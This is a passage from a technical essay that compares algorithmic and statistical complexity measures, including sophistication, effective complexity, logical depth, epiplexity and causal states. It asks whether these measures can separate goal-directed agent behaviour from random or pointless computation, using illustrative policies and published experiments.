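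In underfitting, too much of the structure ends up in the data. Models must be total, which excludes an interpreter that may run forever but not one that stops at a time limit. Bloem and colleagues consider an interpreter that runs the program in the data for at most the number of steps given by the Ackermann function. This function is computable but grows so fast that the limit doesn't affect any program with a remotely realistic running time. The interpreter is total, has a fixed length, and gives any ordinary string a description of nearly minimal length. On some universal machines, this interpreter always determines the sophistication of such strings, so every feasibly computed behaviour has the same small sophistication.

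If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the hash-chain policy's sophistication is at most 500 bits, instead of 4,744, at any significance level slightly above 500. The same limit applies to agents with far more elaborate programs, such as AlphaZero with its 50,000 bytes of training code. Only structure that would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to compute could raise the value above 500 bits.

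Overfitting is the reverse, where the model includes all of *x*. A model that produces only *x* is about as long as the shortest program for *x*. Researchers had not worried about such models because they assumed that some smaller model would always qualify. But Bloem and colleagues show that on some universal machines, every other kind of model adds a constant to the description length, and this constant can be as large as one likes. If it exceeds *c*, only models that contain all of *x* qualify, and sophistication equals Kolmogorov complexity. On such a machine, the coin-flipper's record of 10,000 actions has a sophistication of about 10,000 bits, so noise again scores highest.

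Raising *c* above the penalty prevents overfitting but makes it easier for the time-limited interpreter to qualify, while lowering it can exclude the interpreter but makes overfitting more likely. The right value depends on the lengths of particular programs on a particular machine, and a behaviour record does not determine those lengths.

Bédard's defence of the method doesn't solve this problem either. The proofs that different kinds of model agree compare entire curves and ignore logarithmic differences. Two curves can be very close in this sense even if one drops steeply a few bits before the other, and between the drops their values may differ by thousands of bits. Ignoring small differences also makes underfitting worse, because the interpreter's fixed length is then ignored too.

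Nikolay Vereshchagin proposed the stricter requirement that a short total program be able to compute the model from *x*. Antunes and colleagues report that this "strong" version of sophistication can be much larger than the ordinary one, and that strings with high values can occur with non-negligible probability in some statistical experiments. However, Bloem and colleagues criticise strong models along with other proposals, and say that underfitting affects all known variants. They describe their case against any unambiguous separation of structure from accident as informal, and say they would be happy to be proved wrong. A much tighter limit on computing time would exclude the interpreter, but the result would then depend on the limit.

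In practice, people choose a class of models in advance. According to *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025), estimates of sophistication often rely on the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that gives the shortest total description, or on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises each adjustable parameter. These methods can give definite answers for real records, but the answers depend on the class. For example, a model of the cue-rememberer needs only one bit of memory if the class allows models with memory, but if every model has to be a table that lists an action for each sequence of recent observations, those sequences have to be as long as the corridor.

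## Effective complexity and what the three algorithmic measures have in common

The model in a two-part description can be a program, a set of strings or a probability distribution. If it is a probability distribution, the data specify one of its likely outcomes. In the 1990s, the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a measure based on probability distributions, called effective complexity. They describe it informally as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities.

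Gell-Mann (2002), in *Plectics*, illustrates effective complexity with neckties. A few words about colours and widths describe the pattern of a striped tie, while the pattern of a hand-painted tie takes much longer to describe. Neither description includes soup stains, because they are incidental.

### The exact definition

Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made the definition precise. A model of a string *x* is a computable probability distribution P over finite strings. K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes both the probability of any given string and the entropy H(P), to any requested precision. (The program has to include the entropy because some computable distributions have an entropy that no program can compute.) P qualifies as a model of *x* if it meets two conditions:

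- *x* is typical of P, meaning that P(*x*) is at least 2^(−H(P)(1 + δ)) for a small tolerance δ;
- the total information, K(P) + H(P), is at most K(*x*) + *c*, where *c* is the significance level.

The effective complexity of *x* is the smallest K(P) among all the distributions that qualify.

Ay and colleagues explain the second condition by comparing P to a scientific theory. A good theory is simple, so K(P) should be small, and it favours some outcomes over others, so H(P) should be small too. For example, a uniform distribution over a billion possible theories of physics is simple but explains very little.

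An agent that independently takes action A with probability 0.9 at every step behaves like a biased coin. The distribution for 10,000 tosses of this coin has an entropy of about 4,690 bits and takes perhaps 100 bits to describe. A typical record of the agent's actions has a Kolmogorov complexity of roughly 4,700 bits, so the coin qualifies as a model at a significance level of a few hundred bits, and the record's effective complexity is at most 100 bits. A record of 10,000 As also counts as typical of this coin because it is the most probable outcome. But that record can be described in a few dozen bits, far fewer than the coin's total information, so the second condition rules out the coin as a model of it.

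Effective complexity is low for random strings. If *x* is an incompressible string of *n* binary digits, its model can be the uniform distribution over all *n*-digit binary strings, which has an entropy of *n* bits. Every such string is typical of this distribution. Describing the distribution requires only *n*, which takes about log *n* bits. The description length plus the entropy is within a constant of K(*x*), so Ay and colleagues conclude that the effective complexity of *x* is at most log *n* plus a term of order log log *n*. For 10,000 coin tosses, this is about 14 bits plus a small overhead. A constant string also has low effective complexity, because a short program can describe the distribution that gives it probability 1.

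### Most long records are effectively simple

Effective complexity may be low for too many things. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2010), in *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations*, quote a warning from Gell-Mann and Lloyd: "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" This is not literally true, since Ay and colleagues had proved in an earlier paper that for every length *n* some strings have an effective complexity close to *n*. But the 2010 paper proves a weaker version of the warning, which covers the typical output of any stationary process (a random process whose statistics do not change over time).

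The proof uses the Lempel-Ziv compression method, on which gzip is based. If a process produces *h* bits of entropy per step on average, Lempel-Ziv compresses almost all of its outputs of length *n* to about *hn* bits when *n* is large. The set of all strings of length *n* that the method compresses to fewer than *rn* bits, where *r* is slightly larger than *h*, has at most 2^(rn) members, so the uniform distribution over it has an entropy of at most *rn* bits. Describing this distribution requires only the compression method, *n* and *r*. The description and the entropy therefore add up to only slightly more than *hn* bits, which is about the Kolmogorov complexity of a typical output. The effective complexity is again about log *n*.

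The theorem applies to any agent whose actions form a stationary process, whether or not the agent has a goal. It requires a significance level that grows in proportion to the length of the record. If that level is one per cent of the length, a record of a million actions has a margin of 10,000 bits, and a regularity that saves fewer bits than that may not count.

### McAllister's objection

Gell-Mann accepted that effective complexity depends on the observer. No procedure is guaranteed to find every regularity in an object, and people disagree about which regularities matter. For example, a dry-cleaner looking at a tie cares about the soup stains, not the pattern. In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Competition among different schemata*, he said that an observing "complex adaptive system" determines what is regular and what is incidental. He used the term for any system that compresses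 the data it receives into a model and revises the model based on its results, such as a person, a scientific community or a neural network.

The philosopher James McAllister objected in 2003 that this dependence makes effective complexity unsuitable as a measure of information content. If a string represents something physical, such as a set of measurements, its effective complexity depends on the investigators' interests. If the string is purely formal, the value is close to zero, equal to the Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the criterion that picks out the regular part.

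The definition by Ay and colleagues removes the arbitrariness. For a given universal machine, δ and *c*, each string has exactly one value. But that value is close to zero for the great majority of strings, which is the first of McAllister's three outcomes.

A published reply to McAllister accepts that an object has no unique set of relevant regularities, but argues that its effective complexity can have a unique value once the context of the investigation is clear. The value then reflects the context as well as the object.

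Ay and colleagues show how to state such a context exactly by restricting the models to a set C of distributions. They give two reasons for doing so. A scientist may consider some property important, for example that the fine-structure constant, a basic constant of physics, is about 1/137, and accept only theories that make this value likely. Or the scientist may have separate information, such as the temperature of a gas, that any model of the gas must respect. A constraint can raise the effective complexity but never lower it, because it removes candidates from the minimisation.

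### Could a goal be the constraint?

An observer interested in goals might count only the regularities that serve a goal. For the thermostat, the important property could be the share of temperature readings within one degree of 20 °C. The observer would then accept only models under which the share in the actual record is typical. Ay and colleagues allow constraints of this form, which compare a numerical property of *x* with its expected value under P.

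Such a constraint can correct a fault of sophistication. The robot that opens 1,000 doors needs 10,000 bits of door codes, but the codes count as accidental data under sophistication. If the observer requires every model to open all the doors with certainty, the codes must be part of the model, and the effective complexity rises to about 10,000 bits.

However, the observer has to know the codes to state the constraint. More generally, let K(C) be the length of the shortest program that checks whether a string satisfies a constraint C. If *x* satisfies C, and any mixture of permitted distributions is also permitted, the constraint raises each of Ay and colleagues' bounds, for random strings and for strings that a short program can compute quickly, by at most K(C). For both kinds of string, nearly all of the additional complexity is information the observer supplied.

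A goal constraint therefore requires someone to have already named the goal and to know how to score a record against it. Trying every possible goal doesn't help, because any behaviour fits some utility function. For example, a utility function could reward precisely the 10,000 actions in a coin-flipper's record. The only model certain to earn the full reward is then the distribution that gives this record probability 1, so the effective complexity jumps from about 14 bits to about 10,000. Subtracting K(C) as a penalty for contrived goals removes this increase. But the penalised score of a random or quickly computed record is then small, at most about the size of its score without a goal.

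### The Busy Beaver scale

Gell-Mann's example suggests that effective complexity and logical depth are very different. The energy levels of atomic nuclei look complicated, but physicists believe they follow from two simple theories, quantum electrodynamics and quantum chromodynamics. The calculations are so long that nobody has done most of them. Gell-Mann concludes that the energy levels have low effective complexity and great logical depth.

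Yet Antunes and colleagues prove that depth, sophistication and effective complexity nearly agree if one measures running time on their coarser scale, which replaces it with a program length. The scale is based on the Busy Beaver function:

BB(*n*) = the longest running time of any program of at most *n* bits that eventually halts.

BB(*n*) grows faster than any computable function. If a computable function *f*(*n*) were always at least as large as BB(*n*), we could decide whether any *n*-bit program halts by running it for *f*(*n*) steps, but no algorithm can decide this for every program.

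The rescaled running time is the inverse of this function:

bb(*t*) = the length of the shortest program that halts after running for at least *t* steps.

A program can contain the number *t* and count up to it, so bb(*t*) is never much more than the number of binary digits in *t*. It is often far less, since a program of a few dozen bits can run for 10 to the power 10³⁰ steps. Calculating nuclear energy levels takes an enormous number of steps, but bb of that number is tiny, so Gell-Mann's example is consistent with the theorem.

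For a string *x* of length *n*, the theorem states that there is a constant *e* such that, at every significance level *c*,

bb(depth_(c + e log n)(*x*)) ≤ soph_c(*x*) + *e* log *n*, and

soph_(c + e log n)(*x*) ≤ bb(depth_c(*x*)) + *e* log *n*.

In words, each measure is at most slightly larger than the other if one allows it a slightly larger significance level.

The first inequality holds because a model *p* must halt on every input. Suppose *p* and some data *d* give a nearly shortest description of *x*. Running *p* on every input of the same length as *d* and recording the longest run gives an upper bound on the time *p* takes to compute *x* from *d*. A program needs only *p* and the length of *d* to do this, so it can be just slightly longer than *p*, and it runs for at least as long as *p* takes to compute *x*. The rescaled depth of *x* is therefore at most slightly more than the length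 of *p*.

For the second inequality, suppose that a nearly shortest program for *x* has *k* bits and halts within BB(*l*) steps. Run all programs of *k* bits in parallel, list their outputs in order of running time, and insert a marker whenever a program of *l* bits halts. There are at most 2ˡ markers, and *x* appears before the last one. The number of markers before *x* takes about *l* bits to write down, and it identifies the segment between markers that contains *x*. This segment is the model, and the position of *x* within it is the data. Specifying a position in a large segment takes more bits, but there can be only a few large segments, so identifying one takes correspondingly fewer. The total is about *k* bits, nearly the shortest possible.

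Antunes and colleagues extend the result to effective complexity using Ay and colleagues' comparison of effective complexity with models that are sets. They also prove that the logarithmic margins cannot shrink to a constant. For a record of 10,000 actions, log *n* is about 13 and nobody has worked out *e*, so we can learn little from the theorem about differences of a few hundred bits, but much more about differences of thousands of bits in long records.

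Bédard shows that the equivalence can fail when an observer supplies the observations and measures only the actions, because the observations may help to solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding which programs halt. For example, an antistochastic string of 10,000 digits can have a Kolmogorov complexity of 9,000 bits. If the first half is the observations and the second half is the actions, then the actions, given the observations, have a sophistication of about 4,000 bits but a rescaled depth of about 9,000. Bédard also shows that the rescaled depth of a joint record is roughly the larger of the depth of the observations and the depth of the actions given the observations, which means that a deep environment can hide anything the agent contributes.

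### Why feasible behaviour scores low

The following application to policies is an inference from the results of Antunes and colleagues, who do not discuss agents. It uses the kind of time-limited interpreter that Bloem and colleagues use to show underfitting. Bloem and colleagues set the time limit with the Ackermann function, but a far lower limit is enough for agents.

1. Suppose that a program *q* prints an agent's behaviour record *x*, that *q* is at most *s* bits longer than the shortest program for *x*, and that it halts within *t* steps.
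2. Consider the model "run the data as a program for *t* steps, and print its output if it has halted or nothing if it has not". This model is total, because it stops on every input.
3. The model consists of an interpreter and the number *t*. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the model's length is 500 bits plus the bits needed to specify *t*.
4. With *q* as the data, the model prints *x*. The whole description exceeds K(*x*) by at most *s* bits plus the length of the model.
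5. At any significance level that allows this excess, the sophistication of *x* is at most the length of the model.

Let *t* be 10³⁰. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 32,000 years to run that many. Writing *t* in binary takes 100 bits, so the model has at most 600 bits. If *s* is 100, any record that a nearly shortest program can print within 10³⁰ steps has a sophistication of at most 600 bits at a significance level of 700.

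Even AlphaZero falls under this limit, since a year of self-play on the same supercomputer takes only about 3 × 10²⁵ steps. If its 400,000 bits of training code give a nearly shortest program for a long record of its moves, the sophistication of that record is at most 600 bits. None of those bits describe AlphaZero, because the same model works for every agent and everything that distinguishes one agent from another is in the data.

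The table below gives a generous time limit for printing 10,000 actions of each test policy, with the observations supplied. It assumes that a much shorter program could not print the same record. The minimax player's game has 40 turns, with 30 legal moves per turn.

| Policy | Built-in goal | Sufficient time limit (steps) | Bits to write the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant policy | no | 10⁹ | 30 |
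| Random table | no | 10⁹ | 30 |
| Coin-flipper | no | 10⁹ | 30 |
| Thermostat | yes | 10⁹ | 30 |
| Minimax player | yes | 10⁷⁰ | 233 |
| Cue-rememberer | yes | 10⁹ | 30 |
| Matching-pennies player | yes | 10⁹ | 30 |
| Hash-chain policy | no | 10²⁰ | 67 |

The minimax player needs far more time than any physical computer has, but this adds only about 200 bits to the model. All eight policies have a depth of at most a few hundred bits on the Busy Beaver scale. The choice of universal machine could account for differences this small, so ranking the eight policies by depth is not meaningful.

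The assumption about shorter programs could be wrong for a particular record, because there might be a much shorter program that takes longer to run than any of these limits allow. But by the slow growth law, a fast process that starts from something shallow is very unlikely to produce such a record.

Effective complexity collapses in the same way. Ay and colleagues consider the uniform distribution over all strings that programs of at most *y* bits can print within a time limit. Its entropy is less than *y* + 1 bits, and describing it requires only *y* and the time limit. With *y* = 5,000, this distribution is a simple model for the hash-chain policy's record. Computing it means running more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ programs, which makes it useless as an explanation, but the definition doesn't limit computing time. Antunes and colleagues report that Gell-Mann and Lloyd suggested bounding this time by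 a computable function. A bound that grows exponentially with the length of the record would still allow this distribution.

The collapse therefore also occurs with well-chosen machines and with more than one kind of model. Logical depth avoids it only when measured in steps, and it then ranks the hash-chain policy, which has no goal, above the thermostat.

### What scores high

Ay and colleagues also prove that a string must be extraordinarily deep if its effective complexity is above a certain low threshold. For most strings with a Kolmogorov complexity of 10,000 bits, the threshold is about 14 bits plus some constants. Above it, every nearly shortest program for the string takes more steps than 10,000 to the power 10,000 to the power 10,000 and so on, with 10,000 levels. They compare this sudden jump in depth to a phase transition, such as water turning to steam.

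Programs that run for this long can be used to solve the halting problem for shorter programs. If a record has a sophistication of 5,000 bits, then by the equivalence theorem its nearly shortest programs run longer than any halting program of up to about 5,000 bits minus the logarithmic margin. We can therefore count the steps one of these programs takes to halt, and any program below that length that is still running after the same number of steps will never halt.

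But a record can contain this information and still score low. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a program generated by coin tosses halts. As Bédard explains, its first *j* binary digits are enough to work out which programs of up to *j* bits halt. Those digits are also incompressible, so they score low on all three measures, as a sequence of coin tosses does.

Even an agent that could see which programs halt would not necessarily score high. If its actions report, program by program, which programs shorter than 20 bits halt, a short routine can reproduce the million-letter record from a 20-bit number, so the record's sophistication is at most 20 bits plus a constant.

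## Measures for observers with limited computing time

Most feasible behaviour scores low on sophistication and effective complexity because a short model can leave the agent's program to be encoded in the data part of the description. No observer could use such a description, since finding the program may take longer than the age of the universe. Several measures therefore take computing time into account. The most recent is epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer can extract from data with a fixed amount of computation.

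### Charging programs for their running time

One option is to put a time limit *t* on the programs:

Kᵗ(*x*) = the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *t* steps.

Luis Antunes, Lance Fortnow, Dieter van Melkebeek and N. V. Vinodchandran introduced computational depth, the difference Kᵗ(*x*) − K(*x*). It is near zero for a constant record and for coin tosses. But if the time limit *t* is too short to compute the hashes, the hash-chain policy's 10,000 actions have a depth of about 5,000 bits, so this measure also gives pointless computation a high score.

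In complexity theory, Antunes and Fortnow also used computational depth to characterise how long problems that are easy on average can take on the worst inputs, as *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) explains.

Levin's measure, Kt, has no fixed limit. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(*x*) = the minimum of |*p*| + log₂ time(*p*) over all programs *p* that print *x*.

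The logarithm relates Kt to the time a search takes. There are about 2^|*p*| programs as short as *p*, so running each for time(*p*) steps takes about 2^|*p*| × time(*p*) steps in total. For the *p* that minimises this number, the total is 2 to the power Kt(*x*). Unlike K, Kt is computable, because the program that simply prints *x* limits how long any better program could run.

But running time adds very little to Kt. If each hash takes 1,000 steps, the hash-chain program needs 10¹³ steps, which adds only 43 bits to its 5,000. The record's Kt is therefore half that of coin tosses, even though a search for the program would take about 2⁵⁰⁴³ steps.

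Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) criticise such measures in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* because the output of a pseudorandom generator has a short, fast program but looks like coin tosses to anyone without the seed. They also show that replacing K with Kᵗ in the definition of sophistication doesn't help, because a time-limited interpreter then serves as the model for every string.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

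Epiplexity limits the time that the model may take to compute probabilities. A model here is a program P that defines a probability distribution over strings. Within T steps, it must be able to compute the probability of any given string, and also to generate a random string from the distribution. If X is a random data set, let P\* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the average number of bits it takes to encode the data with that program. Then

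S_T(X) = |P\*| is the epiplexity, and

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)] is the time-bounded entropy.

The requirement to compute probabilities excludes the time-limited interpreter. The interpreter can easily generate a string by running a random program for a while, but to compute the probability of a given string, it would have to find all the programs that print it. For the hash-chain policy, no known method does this without trying about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ programs. A structured record that no short model can predict within the time limit therefore needs a long model.

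Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a short program can specify the uniform distribution and no other model predicts them better. A simple alternating pattern is low on both measures. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They describe this guaranteed amount of structure as very modest, far below what natural data seem to contain.

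### Why pseudorandom behaviour counts as random

Suppose a secure generator stretches a random seed of *k* bits into *n* bits, and the observer is limited to polynomial time. Finzi and colleagues prove that

H(output) > *n* − 2 − *n*ε and S(output) ≤ *c* + *n*ε,

where *c* is a constant and ε is the largest advantage that any fast test has in telling the output from coin tosses. For a secure generator, ε is negligible when the seed is long.

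The proof uses a good model of the generator's outputs as a test to distinguish them from coin tosses. Any model gives most strings a low probability, so a string of coin tosses has a chance of at most 2⁻ʲ of receiving a probability at least 2ʲ times the average. If the generator's outputs received such high probabilities noticeably more often, an observer could use the model to tell them from coin tosses, and the generator would not be secure. The entropy is therefore close to *n*. The total description under the uniform distribution is at most *n* + *c* bits, which leaves almost nothing for the epiplexity.

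This theorem needs a random seed, but the hash-chain policy has a fixed one, and the definition of epiplexity allows the model to contain it. With a budget of more than 10¹³ steps, the best model of the 10,000 actions is the hash-chain program, and the epiplexity is 5,000 bits. For a record of only 4,000 actions, listing them takes fewer bits than using the program, and the epiplexity is close to zero. Epiplexity does not require choosing a significance level, but its value can still jump when a different model becomes the best.

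An observer would never find the seed, but the definition requires only that a good model exist. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) makes a related point when it describes epiplexity as a static, in-principle quantity, independent of how learning is carried out. This criticism applies less to practical estimates, which come from networks that had to learn.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

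Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks to predict the data and estimate how much information the networks have absorbed. Their quicker method uses prequential coding, in which a network encodes each piece of data before training on it. A piece Z_i costs log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) bits, where P_i is the network at that point. If P_M is the final network, the estimate is

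|P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)).

This is the area between the curve of prediction error during training and the curve's final level. For example, suppose a network predicts a choice between two actions, and its error falls steadily from 1 bit per action to 0.2 over 10,000 actions. The area is ½ × 0.8 × 10,000 = 4,000 bits. The area is small for coin tosses, because the error never falls, and for a constant policy, because the error falls to zero almost at once.

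The method is only a heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give an upper bound, and it relies on an identity about Kolmogorov complexity that fails under a time limit.

The more rigorous method, requential coding, gives an explicit code for the network. A "student" network proposes training examples from its own distribution, and a "teacher", usually a network trained on the real data, selects among them. Someone who knows which proposals the teacher selected can reconstruct the student by repeating its training. Each selection takes few bits to encode if student and teacher nearly agree. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that measuring this code length takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one, but Finzi and colleagues found that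 the two usually rank data sets similarly.

### Cellular automata and chess games

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on elementary cellular automata, rows of zeros and ones in which each cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. They trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the networks learned quickly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Rule 30 is chaotic, and the networks made no progress, so entropy was maximal and there was no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways. The networks kept improving with more computation, and epiplexity was high.

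All three rules have equally short programs and take the same time to simulate. They differ in whether a predictor that lacks the computing time for the full simulation can learn useful shortcuts.

In a second experiment with rule 54, some networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows. At moderate computing budgets the direct networks did better, and epiplexity rose with the budget as they learned more patterns. Beyond a certain budget, the networks that wrote out 16 rows suddenly gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned to apply the simple rule step by step.

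Hiding information from the observer can also raise epiplexity. In another test, the networks were given a row of 32 cells with up to five hidden and predicted the result of four steps of rule 30. They had to infer the hidden cells from the part of the result they had already received. Epiplexity grew with the number of hidden cells, although the process that produced the data stayed almost the same. By analogy, if each run comes from a thermostat with a different, unknown set point, a good model must infer the set point from earlier switches, so it contains a procedure that the thermostat itself doesn't need.

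The experiment closest to a record of behaviour used human chess games from Lichess. Networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters were trained on about 5 billion characters. One version of the data gave the moves followed by the final position, and the other gave the final position first. The second order is harder to predict because the network has to infer which moves could lead to that position. This order had higher entropy and higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where the gap vanished.

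After further training on 50,000 examples, networks that had learned from the second order matched the others at chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, so the extra structure was of some use. But the two versions contain the same games, and a trivial program converts one into the other, so Kolmogorov complexity would change by only a few bits. Epiplexity therefore meets the requirement of stability under recoding less well than Kolmogorov complexity does.

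With the same budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, English text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess, and small greyscale images had the lowest. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. In the images, more than 99 per cent of the information was entropy.

### Coffee, cream and grokking

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette had already measured a rise and fall in complexity in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), by simulating cream mixing into coffee on a two-dimensional grid. Entropy increases throughout, but the cup looks most interesting halfway, when tendrils of cream reach into the coffee. They defined "apparent complexity" as the Kolmogorov complexity of a blurred version of the grid. Blurring removes the random positions of individual particles, much as an observer with limited computing time counts detail it can't predict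 as entropy.

They showed analytically that apparent complexity never becomes large if the particles move independently. In simulations with interacting particles, it rose to a maximum comparable to the width of the cup and then fell, but they left proving this as an open problem. Finzi and colleagues later used fluid mixing to illustrate why sophistication misses such structure. With unlimited computation, an observer could reproduce the intricate patterns from simple laws and suitable random starting data.

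In grokking, a neural network first memorises its training examples and, much later, suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. DeMoss and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured the complexity of the networks instead of their data by estimating how far they could compress a network without spoiling its performance. Complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the network generalised. This agrees with a mechanism that *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) had proposed, in which complex solutions with low error are easier to reach than simple ones. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) investigates how early in training one can induce grokking.

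Complexity in these networks was high when they had memorised answers and fell once they had learned a general rule. An agent that pursues a goal across varied circumstances is more like the network after grokking. If so, a fall in complexity during training would be more informative than a high value, but detecting it requires the network's weights, which a record of behaviour does not include.

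### The eight test policies

Epiplexity applies to a distribution over data sets, so suppose an observer records a million runs of each test policy and predicts the actions from the observations. As in the neural estimates, the observer fixes the model in advance and uses it on each run separately. The table below compares a moderate budget of 100 million steps per action with a budget large enough for any of the policies' own programs. The moderate budget is enough for a small neural network but not for a million hashes. The values in the table are inferred from the definition, not measured.

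| Policy | Built-in goal | Moderate budget | Very large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant policy | no | low | low |
| Random table | no | about a million bits | about a million bits |
| Coin-flipper | no | low | low |
| Thermostat | yes | low | low |
| Minimax player | yes | probably high in large games | low |
| Cue-rememberer | yes | low | low |
| Matching-pennies player | yes | low | low |
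| Hash-chain policy | no | about 10,000 bits | about 5,000 bits |

How much structure an observer has to learn from a game depends on its computing time. Finzi and colleagues contrast the short minimax program, which needs exponential time, with AlphaZero's network, which has tens of millions of parameters. An observer that can't search the whole game has to learn about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces, all of which counts as structure. For an observer with enough time for a full search, the same moves have low epiplexity, because the short minimax program can generate them. Even without time for a full search, an observer that could rerun AlphaZero's training instead of storing its network would find AlphaZero's moves simpler.

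The random table scores high because its arbitrary choices recur. With two equally likely observations per step, a million runs contain most histories of up to 19 observations more than once. Storing the action for one of these histories adds one bit to the model and saves one bit each time the history occurs, so the best model stores about a million actions. For the same reason, the measure counts the 10,000 bits of door codes in a robot that opens the same 1,000 doors in every run, although only the robot's stored information serves a goal.

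The hash-chain policy starts every run from the same seed, so the runs are identical. If each run has 10,000 actions, an observer with the moderate budget can store the whole list of actions, and one with the larger budget can use the 5,000-bit program. If the seed changed randomly from run to run, the epiplexity would be close to zero at any realistic budget.

These results depend on fixing the model in advance. The formal definition treats the whole data set as X, so a model may also learn from earlier runs. For the random table, such a model can guess the action when a history first appears and copy that action whenever the history returns. The program needs perhaps a few hundred bits, and the total description is slightly shorter than if the model stored the table. The table's million bits then count as entropy, and the epiplexity is low.

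A similar problem could affect neural networks. A short program can contain the training code and train a network on X while predicting X. According to Finzi and colleagues' formula for prequential coding, this program and a stored network would give total descriptions of the same length at large budgets. Their definition of epiplexity settles ties in favour of the shorter program. Requential coding compresses the stored network further, which may make its total description the shorter of the two. Whether a data set has high epiplexity under the formal definition can therefore depend on how well one can compress a trained network.

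### Structure that serves no task

Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity is "agnostic to whether these structures are relevant to a specific downstream task." For example, an agent could read a row of cells and output the row that rule 54 produces 48 steps later. Its behaviour would have high epiplexity at a moderate budget, even if nothing depended on the result. Unlike the hash-chain policy, this agent doesn't need a secret seed or repeated runs to score high.

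Structure may still be useful to a learner. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate language model on each of five kinds of text. The epiplexity of the text correlated at 0.88 with the model's average score on seven tests, though this is based on only five data points. They then chose training data to increase estimated epiplexity. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this data scored 43.3 per cent on average, compared with 42.8 for the best existing selection method and 42.2 without selection.

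Su and colleagues also rewarded a text generator for increasing a learner's epiplexity. Of two generators with other rewards, one became highly repetitive and the other drifted towards noise. The first generator's samples avoided both extremes better than theirs did. This is direct evidence that an epiplexity estimate can steer a system away from trivial and random output. However, the reward was a proxy, and there is no guarantee that optimising it maximises epiplexity itself.

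The closest application of epiplexity to agents concerns language models that set themselves problems. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use it to study why such self-play often stalls. In one known failure, the model starts to set trivial problems, such as finding a function that returns its input. They argue that problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for the current solver, and that the solver's computing budget must grow as it improves. They measure what a model can learn from the problems and solutions, but do not test whether the model has a goal. No published study appears to have used epiplexity to distinguish goal-directed policies from others.

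*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses the same word for a quantity that does refer to an agent. It is the number of bits that the agent's internal state reveals about the hidden structure of its environment (the mutual information between them). The cue-rememberer would score one bit while it carries the signal down the corridor, and the hash-chain policy would score zero. But someone has to specify which features of the environment count, and an observer who has only a record of behaviour cannot see the agent's internal state.

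## Causal states: how much memory a behaviour needs

An observer who cannot see inside an agent can still ask how much the agent's past affects what it does next. In 1989, the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed a way to measure this. They grouped the possible histories of a system into classes, called causal states, so that all the histories in a class give the same prediction of the future. Their proposal grew into the field of computational mechanics. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), the field refined earlier methods for identifying chaotic dynamics in turbulent fluids.

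Causal states describe a random process, whereas Kolmogorov complexity and the measures built on it describe a single string. Those measures also depend on the choice of programming language, which leaves an unknown constant in their values. The definition of causal states does not involve programs, so values computed from them have no such constant.

### A coin, an alternating sequence and the golden mean process

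Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after both of them. The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. One can therefore draw the process as a diagram of states with arrows between them, where each arrow carries a symbol and a probability. This diagram is the ε-machine (epsilon-machine) of the process. If the process spends a share *p*(*s*) of its time in causal state *s*, its statistical complexity is

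C = Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ (1/*p*(*s*)).

Statistical complexity is the average amount of information about the past that an ideal predictor has to remember. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) uses several simple processes as examples.

- A fair coin has one causal state, because its past makes no difference to its future. C is 0 bits.
- The alternating sequence ABABAB... has two causal states, one for histories that end in A and one for histories that end in B. It spends half its time in each, so C is 1 bit.
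- The golden mean process never produces two Bs in a row. After an A, the next letter is A or B with equal probability, and after a B it is always A. B therefore occurs half as often as A, and the two causal states have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. This gives C = ⅔ log₂ 1.5 + ⅓ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.92 bits. Only a letter that follows an A is uncertain, so the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next letter, is ⅔ of a bit.

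An agent that takes action A with probability 0.9 at every step also has one causal state. This agent scored almost the maximum on *k*(1 − *k*), but its statistical complexity is 0.

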